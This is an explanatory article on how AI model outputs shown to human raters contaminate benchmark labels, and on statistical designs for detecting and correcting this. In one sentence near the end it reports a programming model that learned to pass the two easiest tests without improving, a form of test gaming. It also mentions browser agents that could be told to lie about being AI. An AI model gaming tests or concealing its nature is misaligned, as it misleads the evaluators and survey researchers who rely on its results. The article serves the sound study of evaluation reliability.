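In coding benchmarks, the answer key is often a set of automated tests. According to the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI said in February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, had lost its value because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Such overly strict tests are fairly easy to notice because good models keep failing them. But an audit of failures alone would miss tests that are too lenient, because the model and the key agree when a faulty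 program passes.

### A dataset whose makers acknowledge the circularity

*WhoSaidIt*, the Duolingo dataset on what a sentence reveals about its speaker, combines several kinds of model influence. The researchers started with about 195,000 short texts with unreliable labels. They used GPT-4o to help summarise what annotators should look for, and experts turned the summaries into new guidelines. A language model then labelled the texts using these guidelines, and the researchers compared its labels with the old ones. They chose texts for re-annotation so that the two labels disagreed on about two texts for every one on which they agreed.

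They acknowledge that this may bias the dataset towards the model's decision boundaries. However, annotators recorded their own labels first, and people made every final decision. A senior expert later reviewed selected cases where the annotator and a model disagreed, which is another round of discrepant analysis.

The choice of items had a large effect on scores. On the re-annotated items, the four models tested had F1 scores of 0.39 to 0.44 for recognising that a speaker is a child. When the researchers added the items they had not re-annotated, with their old labels, F1 rose above 0.7. On most of these added items, the earlier model had agreed with the old label. Some of the rise is legitimate, because a test made mainly of disputed items is unusually hard. Some of it may come from mistakes that the models and the old labels share, and the two scores alone are not enough to separate the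 two effects.

*WhoSaidIt* has an advantage over a repair that covers only disagreements, because about a third of its re-annotated items were agreements. If the researchers chose these at random, they could use them to estimate how many errors remain among the agreements they did not re-annotate.

### When several models make the same mistake

Using several models helps only if some disagree with the key where others share its errors. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar three small models' mistakes were on MMStar, a benchmark of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the questions so that the models' answers no longer corresponded, the figure fell to 26–27%.

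This calculation counts an answer as wrong when it differs from the key, which may itself contain errors. If the key is wrong and two models both choose the right answer, their agreement counts toward the 64–74% as a shared mistake, so the true rate is probably lower. On 134 questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, which differed from the key's. Degtiarev and colleagues call these only candidates for correction and leave the decision to human reviewers, since the key may be wrong or the models may share a mistake.

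Suppose a benchmark has four options per question, and 20 errors in its answer key remain hidden because a first model chose the same wrong options. A second model that is right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors, would get four of those questions wrong and would choose the key's option on one or two. But questions that both the first model and the key's writer got wrong are probably harder than average. If the second model gets half of them wrong and chooses the key's option in 70% of those cases, seven errors stay hidden. Each additional model of the same kind would then find fewer errors than the last.

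Agreement between models and the answer key can hide problems, as a software error in the MMStar audit showed. An earlier version of the program had filled in some of the models' answers from the key. After Degtiarev and colleagues fixed the error, the number of questions on which the models unanimously contradicted the key rose elevenfold.

### Re-checking a sample of the agreements

The remedy is to re-check some of the items on which the model and the key agree. For diagnostic tests, the FDA's draft guidance suggested using a perfect test to re-test every disagreement and a random sample of agreements. Hawkins and colleagues worked out how to analyse such a study. They sort the specimens into four groups by the results of the two original tests and re-test a random sample from each group. They then estimate the number of diseased specimens in each group by multiplying its size by the share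 of its sample found to be diseased.

In their invented example, 3,000 specimens give the new test an apparent sensitivity of 90%. Re-testing 200 specimens from each of the four combinations of results from the two tests gives an estimate of 95.6%. Discrepant analysis would have given 98.6%, because it would have missed about 60 diseased specimens that were negative on both tests and 90 healthy ones that were positive on both. The 800 re-tests also estimate sensitivity about as precisely as a perfect test of 1,450 new specimens would.

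For the benchmark of 1,000 questions with unrelated errors, the developers could re-check all 260 disagreements and a random 150 of the 740 agreements. They would expect to find about four errors in the sample, which suggests about 20 among all the agreements. Subtracting those 20 questions, or two percentage points, from the repaired score of 82% gives the correct 80%, with a margin of error of nearly two points either way. With 60 shared errors, a sample of the same size would contain about 11, a clear sign that the repaired score is much too high.

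Even if the developers found no mistakes in a sample of 150 agreements, the error rate among all the agreements could still be about 2%, or 15 questions. On the word-sense benchmark, a clean sample of 300 unreviewed items would put the hidden error rate at no more than about 1%. Reviewing them would take less work than the 363 items that three lexicographers had already reviewed. Philippov and colleagues cite a precedent from 2020, when Alt and colleagues repaired TACRED, a benchmark about relationships between people and organisations mentioned in text. That repair used models to choose examples for review but also included a control sample.

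The re-checkers should not know which items are in dispute, or they may look harder for mistakes in those and check the others less carefully. They will also make mistakes of their own. With 740 agreed questions, a re-checker who wrongly rejects 2% of correct answers will report about 14 errors that don't exist, compared with 20 real ones. A second opinion on each error found in the sample would remove most of these false alarms, and it would take little time because there are so few.

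Correcting a benchmark without such a sample can still be worthwhile. A developer who wants a better answer key for training, and has accurate re-checkers, benefits from each correction even if some errors remain. Deleting self-contradictory questions is sensible whether a model or a person found them. A corrected score is also useful when the bias runs against the conclusion, as when Vendrow and colleagues found that models still failed on easy questions.

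The repaired score is hardest to justify when one model's disagreements with the key determined which items were re-checked and the developer then compares that model with others. The original score may then be fairer, even if the repaired key is more accurate. Developers can publish both scores with little extra work, as Farnsworth and colleagues did for the meningitis panel, together with the number of agreements they re-checked.

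## How to detect contamination in existing data

Suppose a developer finds that a model agrees with the human labels on 73.4% of a set of comments, half of them abusive. That score could come from the running example, where the model is right 70% of the time and the raters adopt its labels at a rate of 0.3. It could also come from a model that is right 89% of the time, compared against raters who never see its labels and are right 80% of the time (0.89 × 0.8 + 0.11 × 0.2 = 0.734).

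The two-by-two tables are identical as well. In both cases, out of every 1,000 comments, the model and the raters agree that 367 are abusive and 367 are harmless, and they disagree on 133 in each direction. No statistic computed from that table can distinguish the two cases, and labelling more comments in the same way would only measure the same four numbers more precisely.

Once the total is known, the table contains only three independent numbers, but the developer has at least six unknowns to estimate: the share of comments that are abusive, the sensitivity and specificity of both the model and the raters, and the adoption rate. Detecting contamination therefore requires a different kind of data.

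### Latent-class models

Extra raters look like a promising source of such data. Medical statisticians often use a latent-class model to evaluate several imperfect tests at once. The model treats the patient's true condition as an unobserved ("latent") variable and estimates each test's accuracy from how often the tests agree. AI researchers use a version that Dawid and Skene published in 1979.

The usual versions assume conditional independence, meaning that labellers' errors are unrelated once the true label is fixed. Under that assumption, labellers can agree more often than chance only because they are all detecting the truth, so one who agrees strongly with the others must be accurate. Suppose there are two equally common labels and each labeller has the same error rate on both. Let x be twice a labeller's accuracy minus one, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For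 any two labellers, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their x values.

The 70% model agrees with each of two blind raters on 62% of comments, and the raters agree with each other on 68%. This gives x² = 0.24 × 0.24 / 0.36 = 0.16 for the model, so x is 0.4 and its estimated accuracy is 70%, which matches its true accuracy.

If both raters see the model's labels and each copies 30% of them, the model agrees with each rater on 73.4% of comments, while the raters agree with each other on only 68.4%. The same calculation then gives the model an accuracy of 89%, which is 19 points too high. The model appears to be the best of the three labellers because it agrees with the raters more than they agree with each other. The analyst can't detect the error from the fit, which is perfect because three labellers provide exactly as many numbers as the latent-class model has unknowns.

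With four or more labellers, analysts can check the fit of a latent-class model, but the usual checks are unreliable. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) simulated four tests, two of which made related errors in patients with the disease. The latent-class model typically overestimated the sensitivity of those two tests by about nine percentage points. One common check flagged the related pair in only 12% of the datasets and wrongly flagged the two unrelated tests in 65%.

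The paper explains this with an example in which all four tests have 90% sensitivity and specificity. Related errors raised agreement between tests 1 and 2 from 82% to 87%. The latent-class model accounted for nearly all of this increase by overestimating the accuracy of those two tests, and then predicted too little agreement between tests 3 and 4 (79% instead of 82%). An analyst would have looked for a problem with tests 3 and 4, when the related errors were in tests 1 and 2.

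It is sometimes reasonable to assume that errors are independent. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* found no convincing evidence of related errors between different laboratory methods for reading a gene. But a rater who has read the model's label is not independent of the model. Adding more AI labellers doesn't help much. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine automated judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

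Other latent-class models allow for related errors. *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) found that one type gave much better estimates when the analyst knew which tests were related, but often had computational problems when the analyst did not. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019) reports that models with different assumptions about how errors are related can all fit well and still give different accuracy estimates, so the data rarely show which assumptions are right.

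The analyst may know that every rater saw labels from the same AI model. If so, and if three or more raters labelled each comment, the analyst can fit one latent-class model to the comments the AI model labelled abusive and another to those it labelled harmless. The AI model's label is the same throughout each group, so raters who copy it independently of one another no longer have related errors. In the running example, this recovers the AI model's true accuracy of 70%. The method fails if raters tend to copy the same mistakes. If half of the AI model's mistakes are so plausible that all three raters adopt them, and the raters copy nothing else, the analysis treats most of those mistakes as correct labels and estimates the accuracy at about 81%.

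In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) study panels of language models that classify items as positive or negative. They prove that if the models' errors may depend on each other in any way, the true share of positive items could be anything from 0% to 100%, because the models' answers could be unrelated to the truth. Assuming only that positive items get at least as many positive answers as negative items do doesn't narrow this range.

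Separately measured error rates help bound the model's accuracy. By one of their results, applied to grading, if raters approve at least a fraction a of right answers, reject at least a fraction b of wrong ones, and approve a fraction r of all answers, the model's accuracy lies between (r + b − 1) / b and r / a. For example, if raters approve 73.4% of all answers and are known to approve at least 80% of right answers and reject at least 50% of wrong ones, the model is right between 47% and 92% of the time. This range is wide, but it holds however the errors are related.

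### Relabelling a random sample blind

The strongest test is to draw a random sample of the items, have people label them without seeing the model's output, and compare the model's agreement with the old and new labels. In the running example, agreement is 73.4% with the old labels and 62% with the new ones. A sample of 400 comments would measure that 11-point gap to within about 6 points either way, and the adoption rate of 0.3 to within about 0.12. This is enough to detect the contamination, though not to measure it precisely. (The blind labels can also be used to correct the score.)

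Other differences between the two groups of raters could also produce a gap. If the original raters worked blind and were right 80% of the time, but the new ones are right 70% of the time, the model's agreement with the raters falls from 62% to 58% without any contamination. Clearer instructions or more time in the first round would have a similar effect. The developer can rule these out by recruiting one new group and randomly choosing who sees the model's labels. If the old labels resemble those of the new raters who saw the model's labels, and not those of the blind ones, the model's influence is the most likely explanation.

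The gap measures influence, not damage, since some of the labels may have changed for the better.

### Comparing labels influenced by different models

A developer with no blind labels can look for an own-model advantage. This requires at least two sets of labels, each made by people who saw a different model's output, and both models must be scored on both sets. Suppose model A is right 70% of the time and model B 80%, with unrelated errors, and raters copy either one at a rate of 0.3:

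| | Raters saw A's labels | Raters saw B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Score of model A | 73.4% | 62.0% |
| Score of model B | 66.2% | 77.6% |

A leads by 7.2 points on the labels it influenced, and B leads by 15.6 points on the labels B influenced. B is more accurate, which lowers A's lead and raises B's by the same amount, so averaging the two leads removes this effect and gives an own-model advantage of 11.4 points. Dividing that by the share of comments on which A and B disagree (38%) gives an adoption rate of 0.3. This calculation requires neither true labels nor conditional independence. If raters copy the two models at different rates, the result is the average of those rates.

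The test is most convincing when the developer randomly assigns items to the two models, as in the parser experiment, but old data rarely come from random assignment. A company may have used A for product reviews because A was good at them, and A would then agree with those labels more often than the other model even if no rater had copied it. A model trained on a set of labels will also agree with them, which can look exactly like influence on the raters.

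If the models are similar, finding no advantage is weak evidence that the labels are clean. If two models agree on 95% of items, an adoption rate of 0.3 would produce an advantage of only 1.5 points. The test also can't detect any influence that raises both models' scores equally.

*Project Kaleidoscope* (2026) describes an evaluation tool for which this test would be useful. An automated judge suggests labels to reviewers, who must choose a label themselves instead of approving the suggestion. The reviewed labels then determine which automated judges agree with people well enough to count towards the final score. A judge that supplied the suggestions, or one that makes similar mistakes, would qualify more easily. Repeating the review with suggestions from a different judge would show how large this advantage is.

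### Planting wrong outputs

If labelling is still under way, the developer can plant wrong model outputs among the real ones and count how many the raters accept. If raters accept 30% of 200 planted outputs, the 95% margin of error is about 6 points either way. The margin is wider if a few people did all the labelling, because each person tends to be consistently careful or careless. With ten raters who each saw 20 planted outputs, and a correlation of 0.1 between answers from the same rater, it grows to about 11 points.

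The acceptance rate is only an upper limit on the adoption rate on errors, so the developer also needs blind labels for the same items. If blind raters give the planted answer 20% of the time, the adoption rate on errors is (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20), or about 0.13. With 200 plants and 200 blind labels, the margin of error is about 0.10, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.03 to 0.23. A useful estimate requires many more plants.

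The result also depends on which mistakes the developer plants. Beck and colleagues found that people catch typos far more often than errors about the rules, so an audit that used only typos would make the raters look more vigilant than they are. Mistakes the model has made and an expert has confirmed are better to plant than invented ones.

Planted items can only test current raters. If the original raters have left, or used a different form, the result is only indirect evidence about the old labels. Developers also have to remove the planted items from the dataset afterwards.

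### Weaker signs

Agreement among raters may rise once they start seeing a model's output, but it is an insensitive sign of contamination, as it was for the pathologists who corrected a model's drafts. In the running example, copying raises agreement only from 68% to 68.4%, or to 73% if the model is right 90% of the time. Clearer instructions, practice and easier items can also raise agreement without any influence from a model.

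High agreement between people and a model isn't by itself evidence of contamination. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between language models and people closely follows agreement among people, and both are lower on tasks that people find hard to label consistently.

Decision times are also hard to interpret. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* found that suggestions sped up policy experts but not crowdworkers, although both groups adopted many of them. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people spent about 55 seconds on a suggestion whether it was right or wrong, and whether or not they judged it correctly. Very short times are more informative, since somebody who approves a 400-word answer in three seconds can't have read it. But that person may be clicking at random instead of following the model.

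Copied wording is stronger evidence when raters write reference answers or explanations. A shared ordinary phrase is weak evidence, because a person and a model summarising the same report will both borrow from it. A rater is much less likely to arrive independently at the model's invented quotation or misspelled name.

### Raters who consult a chatbot on their own

Labels that the developer believes are blind may still be contaminated, because raters can paste the task into a chatbot. The best-known estimate comes from the 2023 paper *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, in which 161 people on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants, summarised scientific abstracts. A classifier trained on machine-written summaries and human ones from before ChatGPT estimated that about 35% of the participants' summaries were written with a language model.

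For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran surveys about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They mainly looked for participants who copied a question and pasted in text from elsewhere, or who pasted in an answer to every open question. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older site for paid online tasks. Each figure comes from only about 50 people, so the Prolific rate could be from 2% to 19%. This study and the earlier one used different tasks and detection methods, so the lower figure on Prolific doesn't show that chatbot use there has fallen. But the gap between the two sites is too large to be due to chance, so where a developer recruits raters evidently matters a great deal.

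Nobody knows how accurate these methods are, because neither study could observe what participants did. Asking participants is not enough. In the 2023 study, the strictest criteria identified 31 people as users, but only 11 of them admitted it. All of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using a chatbot, including those who had been flagged. Frequent switching between browser tabs was a poor indicator of chatbot use, with many false alarms and misses.

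Researchers also rely on signs that may mislead them. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed language model use, and 28 of the 44 named unusually fast completion as a sign. Yet the participants Xu and Malkin suspected of using language models took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes against six, although this difference could be due to chance. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude that reliable detection is not yet feasible.

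Most of this research concerns written answers, but a label is usually a single click, so there is no writing style to analyse and no pasted text to detect. Copying the item's text can still be detected, and *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a labelling study of posts about well-being, flagged participants who did so. This check would miss a rater who photographs the screen with a phone.

AI agents that operate a web browser can complete the whole task. When Xu and Malkin tested three of them in February 2026, one refused every survey, and the other two usually disclosed that they were AI when asked. One of those two entered its answers without producing any of the keyboard signals that a person's typing would. A participant could tell an agent to lie, and newer agents may behave differently.

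When raters consult a chatbot, the effect on a score depends on which one they use. If 8% of the labels in the running example come directly from the model under evaluation, its blind score rises from 62% to 65%. If they come from an equally accurate chatbot with unrelated errors, the score hardly changes. The blind relabelling test is at greater risk. If raters secretly consult the evaluated model, the supposedly blind labels resemble the contaminated ones, and the measured adoption rate would be 0.24 instead of 0.3.

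### A detector based on item response theory

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, look for wrong labels without collecting any new human ones. Item response theory is a set of methods that psychologists developed for analysing exams. Here, the exam questions are benchmark items and the students are AI models. The probability that a model's answer matches the answer key is

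P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Very weak models match the key with probability c and very strong ones with probability d.

Stronger models should match the key more often if it is right, which puts d close to 1, and less often if it is wrong. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flag the item if 0 fits better. They applied this to 114 models and about 21,000 items from seven benchmarks. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong labels. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% were either mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. GPT-5.4 made these judgements by weighing several strong models' opinions, so they are not independent of the method under test. A much simpler rule, counting how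 many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, did nearly as well: 91.5% of its top 200 items had wrong labels.

Land and Bikel then checked which models agreed with the flagged labels. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model, agreed 78% of the time on preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for other reward models. They suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them. They call the result a screening signal, not proof, and the training data that could settle the question are not public.

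Either way, the labels would have influenced the model. When labels are contaminated, the model influences the raters instead, but this would leave a similar trace. In the running example, the model whose labels the raters saw agrees with 57% of the wrong labels (132 of 230), while an equally accurate model with unrelated errors agrees with 30%. That 27-point gap is more than twice the own-model advantage of 12.6 points over the whole dataset, so likely mislabels are a good place to look for an own-model advantage.

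The model's answers and the human labels alone can't show which influenced the other. Dates sometimes can, because a model cannot have influenced labels made before it existed, although an earlier version might have. A model's answers may also match wrong labels because the model and the raters share a bias, such as a preference for longer replies.

The method can find a copied mistake only if stronger models avoid it. If they make the same mistake, their answers will match the wrong label and the method will miss it. It should therefore work best on old datasets whose raters saw an outdated model. Land and Bikel also had to leave out 1,685 items on which every generative model gave the same answer, which usually matched the key. On some hard items, strong models converge on a plausible wrong answer, so the method flags a correct label.

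A developer could have the flagged items relabelled blind, but would also need to include a random sample of the unflagged items. Relabelling only the flagged items would be discrepant analysis again, with a panel of models in place of a single model.

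## Study designs that keep labels independent

Developers usually need new blind labels to prove that old ones are contaminated, so it is better to collect independent labels from the start. Medical reviewers have a useful method for working out what that requires. *QUADAS-3* (2026), by Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues, revises the QUADAS checklist so that reviewers first describe an ideal test accuracy trial for their question, then look at how a real study falls short of it. The ideal trial doesn't have to be practical. According to the University of Bristol, it is meant to help reviewers focus their assessment of bias and decide whether a study's results apply to their question.

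### An ideal trial for human-labelled data

Reviewers who use QUADAS-3 look for bias in four areas: the participants, the index test, the target condition and the analysis. In an evaluation of an AI model, the participants are the items. Ideally, the developer draws them at random from the tasks the model will be used for, and neither adds nor drops any because of the model's outputs. The developer also fixes the model's version and stores its outputs before comparing them with any label.

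Before reading any outputs, the researchers write down what the labels should record (the target condition), the list of categories, and how much checking is enough to settle a case. Two or more competent people who have not previously seen output from this model or a closely related one then label every item, with enough time and access to sources. Another person with no previous exposure to such output resolves their disagreements, and the analysis includes every item.

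Raters who grade answers or compare replies have to read the model's output. In the ideal trial for these raters, they see the answer but not the model's name, its stated confidence score or an automated judge's verdict. If the answer depends on outside facts, they establish those facts before reading it.

QUADAS-3 reviewers judge each accuracy estimate separately, not the study as a whole as in the previous version. Separate judgments suit AI data because one set of labels can support several estimates of unequal quality. In the running example, the score of the model whose labels the raters saw is off by 3.4 points, but its lead over an equally accurate, unrelated model is off by 12.6 points.

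### Labels and answers made without the model

The most direct way to make labels more independent is to hide the model's output from raters. Raters see only the item and the instructions, and the developer matches their labels to the model's output after labelling has closed. This reduces the adoption rate to zero if raters don't consult a chatbot on their own. Raters and the model can still make mistakes on the same items, because those items are hard for both.

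Blind labelling can take longer, but it doesn't always. Choi and colleagues' policy experts worked less than half as fast without suggestions, whereas the blind group in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* needed only about 15 hours in all, less than the groups with suggestions.

For open questions, an expert can write a reference answer before anyone reads the model's. Graders can then compare the two without relying on the model's explanation to judge what is right. The order matters, as *Editing with AI* (2025) shows. Doctors answered patients' questions either from scratch or by editing a model's draft, and they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts. Their edits included far more deletions and substitutions than additions. If a developer used the edited texts as reference answers, the model would match 110 of the 144 exactly, because it had written them. The edited texts therefore couldn't serve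 as a check on the model, though the drafts may well have been good, since the edited answers received 7 harmful ratings and the unaided ones 14.

An independent reference answer is still only one expert's answer. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) used one clinician's replies to patients as drafts for another clinician and estimated that this would reduce the second clinician's editing by only 24%. The best commercial model did about as well. A poor match with a single reference answer can therefore mean the model chose a different but acceptable reply.

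Dietz suggests having experts list the facts a good answer must contain, and then having a language model look for them in the outputs. Two doctors who would phrase a reply differently may still agree that it has to mention a drug interaction. The experts need to finish the list before they read any outputs, or it may drift towards what the outputs contain. Someone also has to check a sample of the outputs for the listed facts without seeing the language model's decisions.

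### Judging first and seeing the output afterwards

Sometimes a developer wants both the model's suggestions and an independent label. Psychologists have a standard procedure for this, the Judge-Advisor System, which *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used to study advice from several AI systems. The participant makes a judgement and rates their confidence, sees the AI's advice, then gives a final judgement and confidence rating. The researchers keep both judgements. A developer who labels data this way can score the model against the first label and use the second for training.

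Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, compared having people judge before seeing an AI's rating with the usual order, in which they see the rating first. They had 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A supposed AI system gave a rating that fitted the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. In the third case, 66.2% of the people who judged before seeing the AI's rating were right, compared with 36.8% of those who judged after seeing it. The rating influenced the second group even though it was no longer on the screen when they gave this judgement.

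When the AI was right, 63.2% of people who saw its rating first judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged before seeing it. A larger experiment with 260 people and nine cases confirmed the harm from wrong ratings. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI suggested guilt, people who judged first put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, compared with 28 for those who saw the AI's rating first.

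In the smaller experiment, the people who judged first then saw the AI's wrong rating and could confirm or change their answer. The share with the right answer fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. A developer who kept only the final answers would have lost most of the benefit of asking for a judgement first.

Of the 76 people who saw the AI's wrong rating first, only 15 confirmed it, although Dietz cites this experiment as evidence that people usually agree blindly with a judge. Another 35 chose "medium", between the AI's rating and the right answer. A log that records only whether raters accepted a suggestion unchanged would miss this partial influence.

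Experts using a real tool were less influenced by the AI. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists check each of 40 dog x-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's opinion along with the x-ray, and eight saw it only after recording their own. The first group's final answers matched the AI on 91% of findings and the second group's on 89%. For findings the AI had flagged as present, the figures were 71% and 65%. The gap came mostly from non-urgent findings.

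The radiologists who judged first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, or about 5% of those that had conflicted with the AI. Their provisional answers had matched the AI's on about 88% of findings, which implies an adoption rate of roughly 0.25 in the group that saw the AI's opinion first. With so few radiologists, the true rate could be anywhere from close to zero to nearly 0.5. Still, the comparison suggests that the share of labels people revise after judging first can understate how much a suggestion would have swayed them if they had seen it at the start. *First Impressions* (2026) found a similar pattern with AI summaries of product reviews, which influenced people most when read before the reviews and often didn't change their opinions when read after.

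Expertise alone is poor protection when people see a model's suggestion before making their own judgment. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced readers were right 82.3% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong, while inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These figures compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't measure how often readers adopted a suggestion. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, recommends that pathologists make an independent first reading before they see the AI's marks, and that the software record each time they overrule it.

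Recording how confident raters are in each label is also worthwhile. In an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between people and an AI, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of initial confidence on a five-point scale went with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. So if raters saw the model's output before labeling, their low-confidence labels are the most likely to have been influenced by it.

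Judging before seeing the model's answer need not take longer. Both groups of radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image, although individual times varied so much that a modest difference could have gone undetected. Raters who see the model's answer after every item may also learn its habits. Someone who has watched a model mark sarcasm as abuse fifty times may start to do the same, and their later judgements are then no longer independent of the model, even though they still judge first. Showing the model's answers only after a whole batch is complete would reduce this risk.

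### Letting some raters see a model

Developers who want fast training labels can show raters the model's suggestions for the training data and have different people label the test data blind. If 500 blind test labels accompany 10,000 assisted training labels, the extra work is about 5%. This keeps the model's suggestions, and any habits the first group has picked up, from affecting the test labels. However, if the developer wrote the instructions after looking at the model's output, both groups will use categories shaped by that output, as happened when two of Choi's experts started from GPT-4's list of topics. The two groups also need the same training, or differences in their skill will look like model errors.

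In randomised exposure, raters see the model's label for a randomly chosen half of the items. The other half provides a blind score, and researchers can estimate the adoption rate from the difference between the two sets. In the running example, 500 comments in each set would be enough to estimate an adoption rate of 0.3 to within about 0.13. However, half of the labels remain contaminated, so the design is more useful for measuring contamination than for preventing it.

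*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a medical study whose design labelling studies could adapt. Four radiologists reviewed a first reader's opinion on mammograms from 220 women. For each radiologist, the researchers randomly chose which cases came with an AI's opinion and which with a colleague's, and separately whether to reveal the source. The odds of overturning a wrong opinion were about twice as high when it came from the AI. Every case came with an opinion, so a labelling study that copied this design would need a third condition in which labellers see none.

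The adoption rate in such a trial may differ from the rate in ordinary work. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models a judge who follows an algorithm more readily after seeing its recommendations in a larger share of cases. If raters behave like this, a pilot that shows suggestions on a tenth of the items will underestimate how often raters adopt them when every item has one.

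Raters can also get suggestions from a helper model that is not under evaluation. Similarly, when medical researchers combine several imperfect tests into one reference standard, they can avoid incorporation bias by leaving out the test being evaluated, as Umemneku Chikere and colleagues explain. When raters use a helper, the evaluated model's score becomes (1 − λ)A0 + λa, where a is the share of items on which the two models agree. The table gives the results for the running example at an adoption rate of 0.3.

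| Source of the suggestions | Agreement with the evaluated model | Label accuracy | Evaluated model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% | 62% |
| Unrelated model, right 70% of the time | 58% | 77% | 60.8% |
| Unrelated model, right 90% of the time | 66% | 83% | 63.2% |
| Similar model, right 70% of the time, shares two thirds of the errors | 80% | 77% | 67.4% |
| The evaluated model | 100% | 77% | 73.4% |

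A strong helper model that is unrelated to the evaluated model gives better labels than blind raters do and hardly changes the score. But models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the developer should measure how often the two models agree before relying on the helper. The helper also becomes unsuitable as one of the models being compared in the same evaluation.

### Blinded re-checking and automatic checks

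People who re-check disputed labels should not know which answer came from the model and which from the existing answer key, so that they don't favor either because of its reputation. The safest procedure is for them to answer the question themselves before seeing the two candidates in random order, since both may be wrong. A distinctive writing style may still reveal which answer is the model's.

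Blinding doesn't solve the selection problem created by re-checking only disagreements. In the earlier benchmark of 1,000 questions, the model is right 80% of the time and its errors are unrelated to those in the key. If blind re-checkers look only at the 260 disagreements and make random mistakes on 10% of them, the model's score rises to 83%. That is well below the 87.4% that resulted when re-checkers accepted 30% of the model's errors, but still three points too high. Re-checking a random sample of agreements as well would reveal the remaining gap.

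Automatic checks can replace the human verdict. A program passes a set of tests or fails, and proof-checking software accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Confident prose has no effect on either result, and each extra check takes little effort once the tests or the formal statement exist.

When tests or proof checkers supply the labels, people still have to decide what to test or prove. The programming model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to pass the two easiest tests without becoming more accurate on the full set. Similarly, a valid proof can establish a different statement from the one the user meant. If the evaluated model wrote the tests or the formal statement, a person who approves them after reading its explanation has no independent answer to check them against. Somebody who hasn't seen the model's solution should write them instead. Many tasks can't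 be checked by tests or proofs, such as judging whether a reply to a grieving person is kind.

### Correcting a large set with a small blind sample

A developer who already has 10,000 contaminated labels can get a sound score without replacing them all. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) shows how to combine many possibly biased measurements with a few trustworthy ones. In the paper, the possibly biased measurements are predictions from a machine-learning system, but a developer can use agreement with contaminated labels instead.

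The developer draws 500 comments at random and has new raters label them blind. For each comment, let f be 1 if the model agrees with the old label and 0 if it doesn't, and let y be the same for the new label. Then

corrected score = average of f over all the old labels − average of (f − y) over the blind sample

The second term, which Angelopoulos and colleagues call the rectifier, estimates how much the old labels inflate the score. In the running example it is 11.4 points, and subtracting it from 73.4% gives the blind score of 62%. The correction doesn't depend on why the old labels differ from the new ones, so the developer doesn't need to know the adoption rate or assume it is the same for every item.

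The developer could also use only the 500 blind labels, which would give 62% with a margin of error of about 4 points. The formula above has a slightly larger margin, about 5 points. The old and new raters make separate mistakes, so the difference between f and y varies more from comment to comment than y does.

A refined version avoids this by giving the cheap measurement less weight. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) uses this version to compare translation systems. The cheap measurement is multiplied by a weight in both terms, which leaves the estimate unbiased for any fixed weight. With the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human labels alone. In the running example, the best weight is about 0.26, and the margin is 4.1 points instead of 4.3.

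That is a small gain from 10,000 labels. Gao and colleagues show that a very large set of proxy measurements reduces the number of human labels needed by roughly the square of the correlation between the proxy and human measurements. The correlation here is only about 0.25, so the reduction is about 6%. An automated judge with a correlation of 0.6 with blind labels would give a 36% reduction. Contaminated labels may therefore be useful for training but add almost nothing to a valid estimate of the model's score. They would add more if some comments were much harder than others, because the old and new labels would then tend to be wrong on the same comments.

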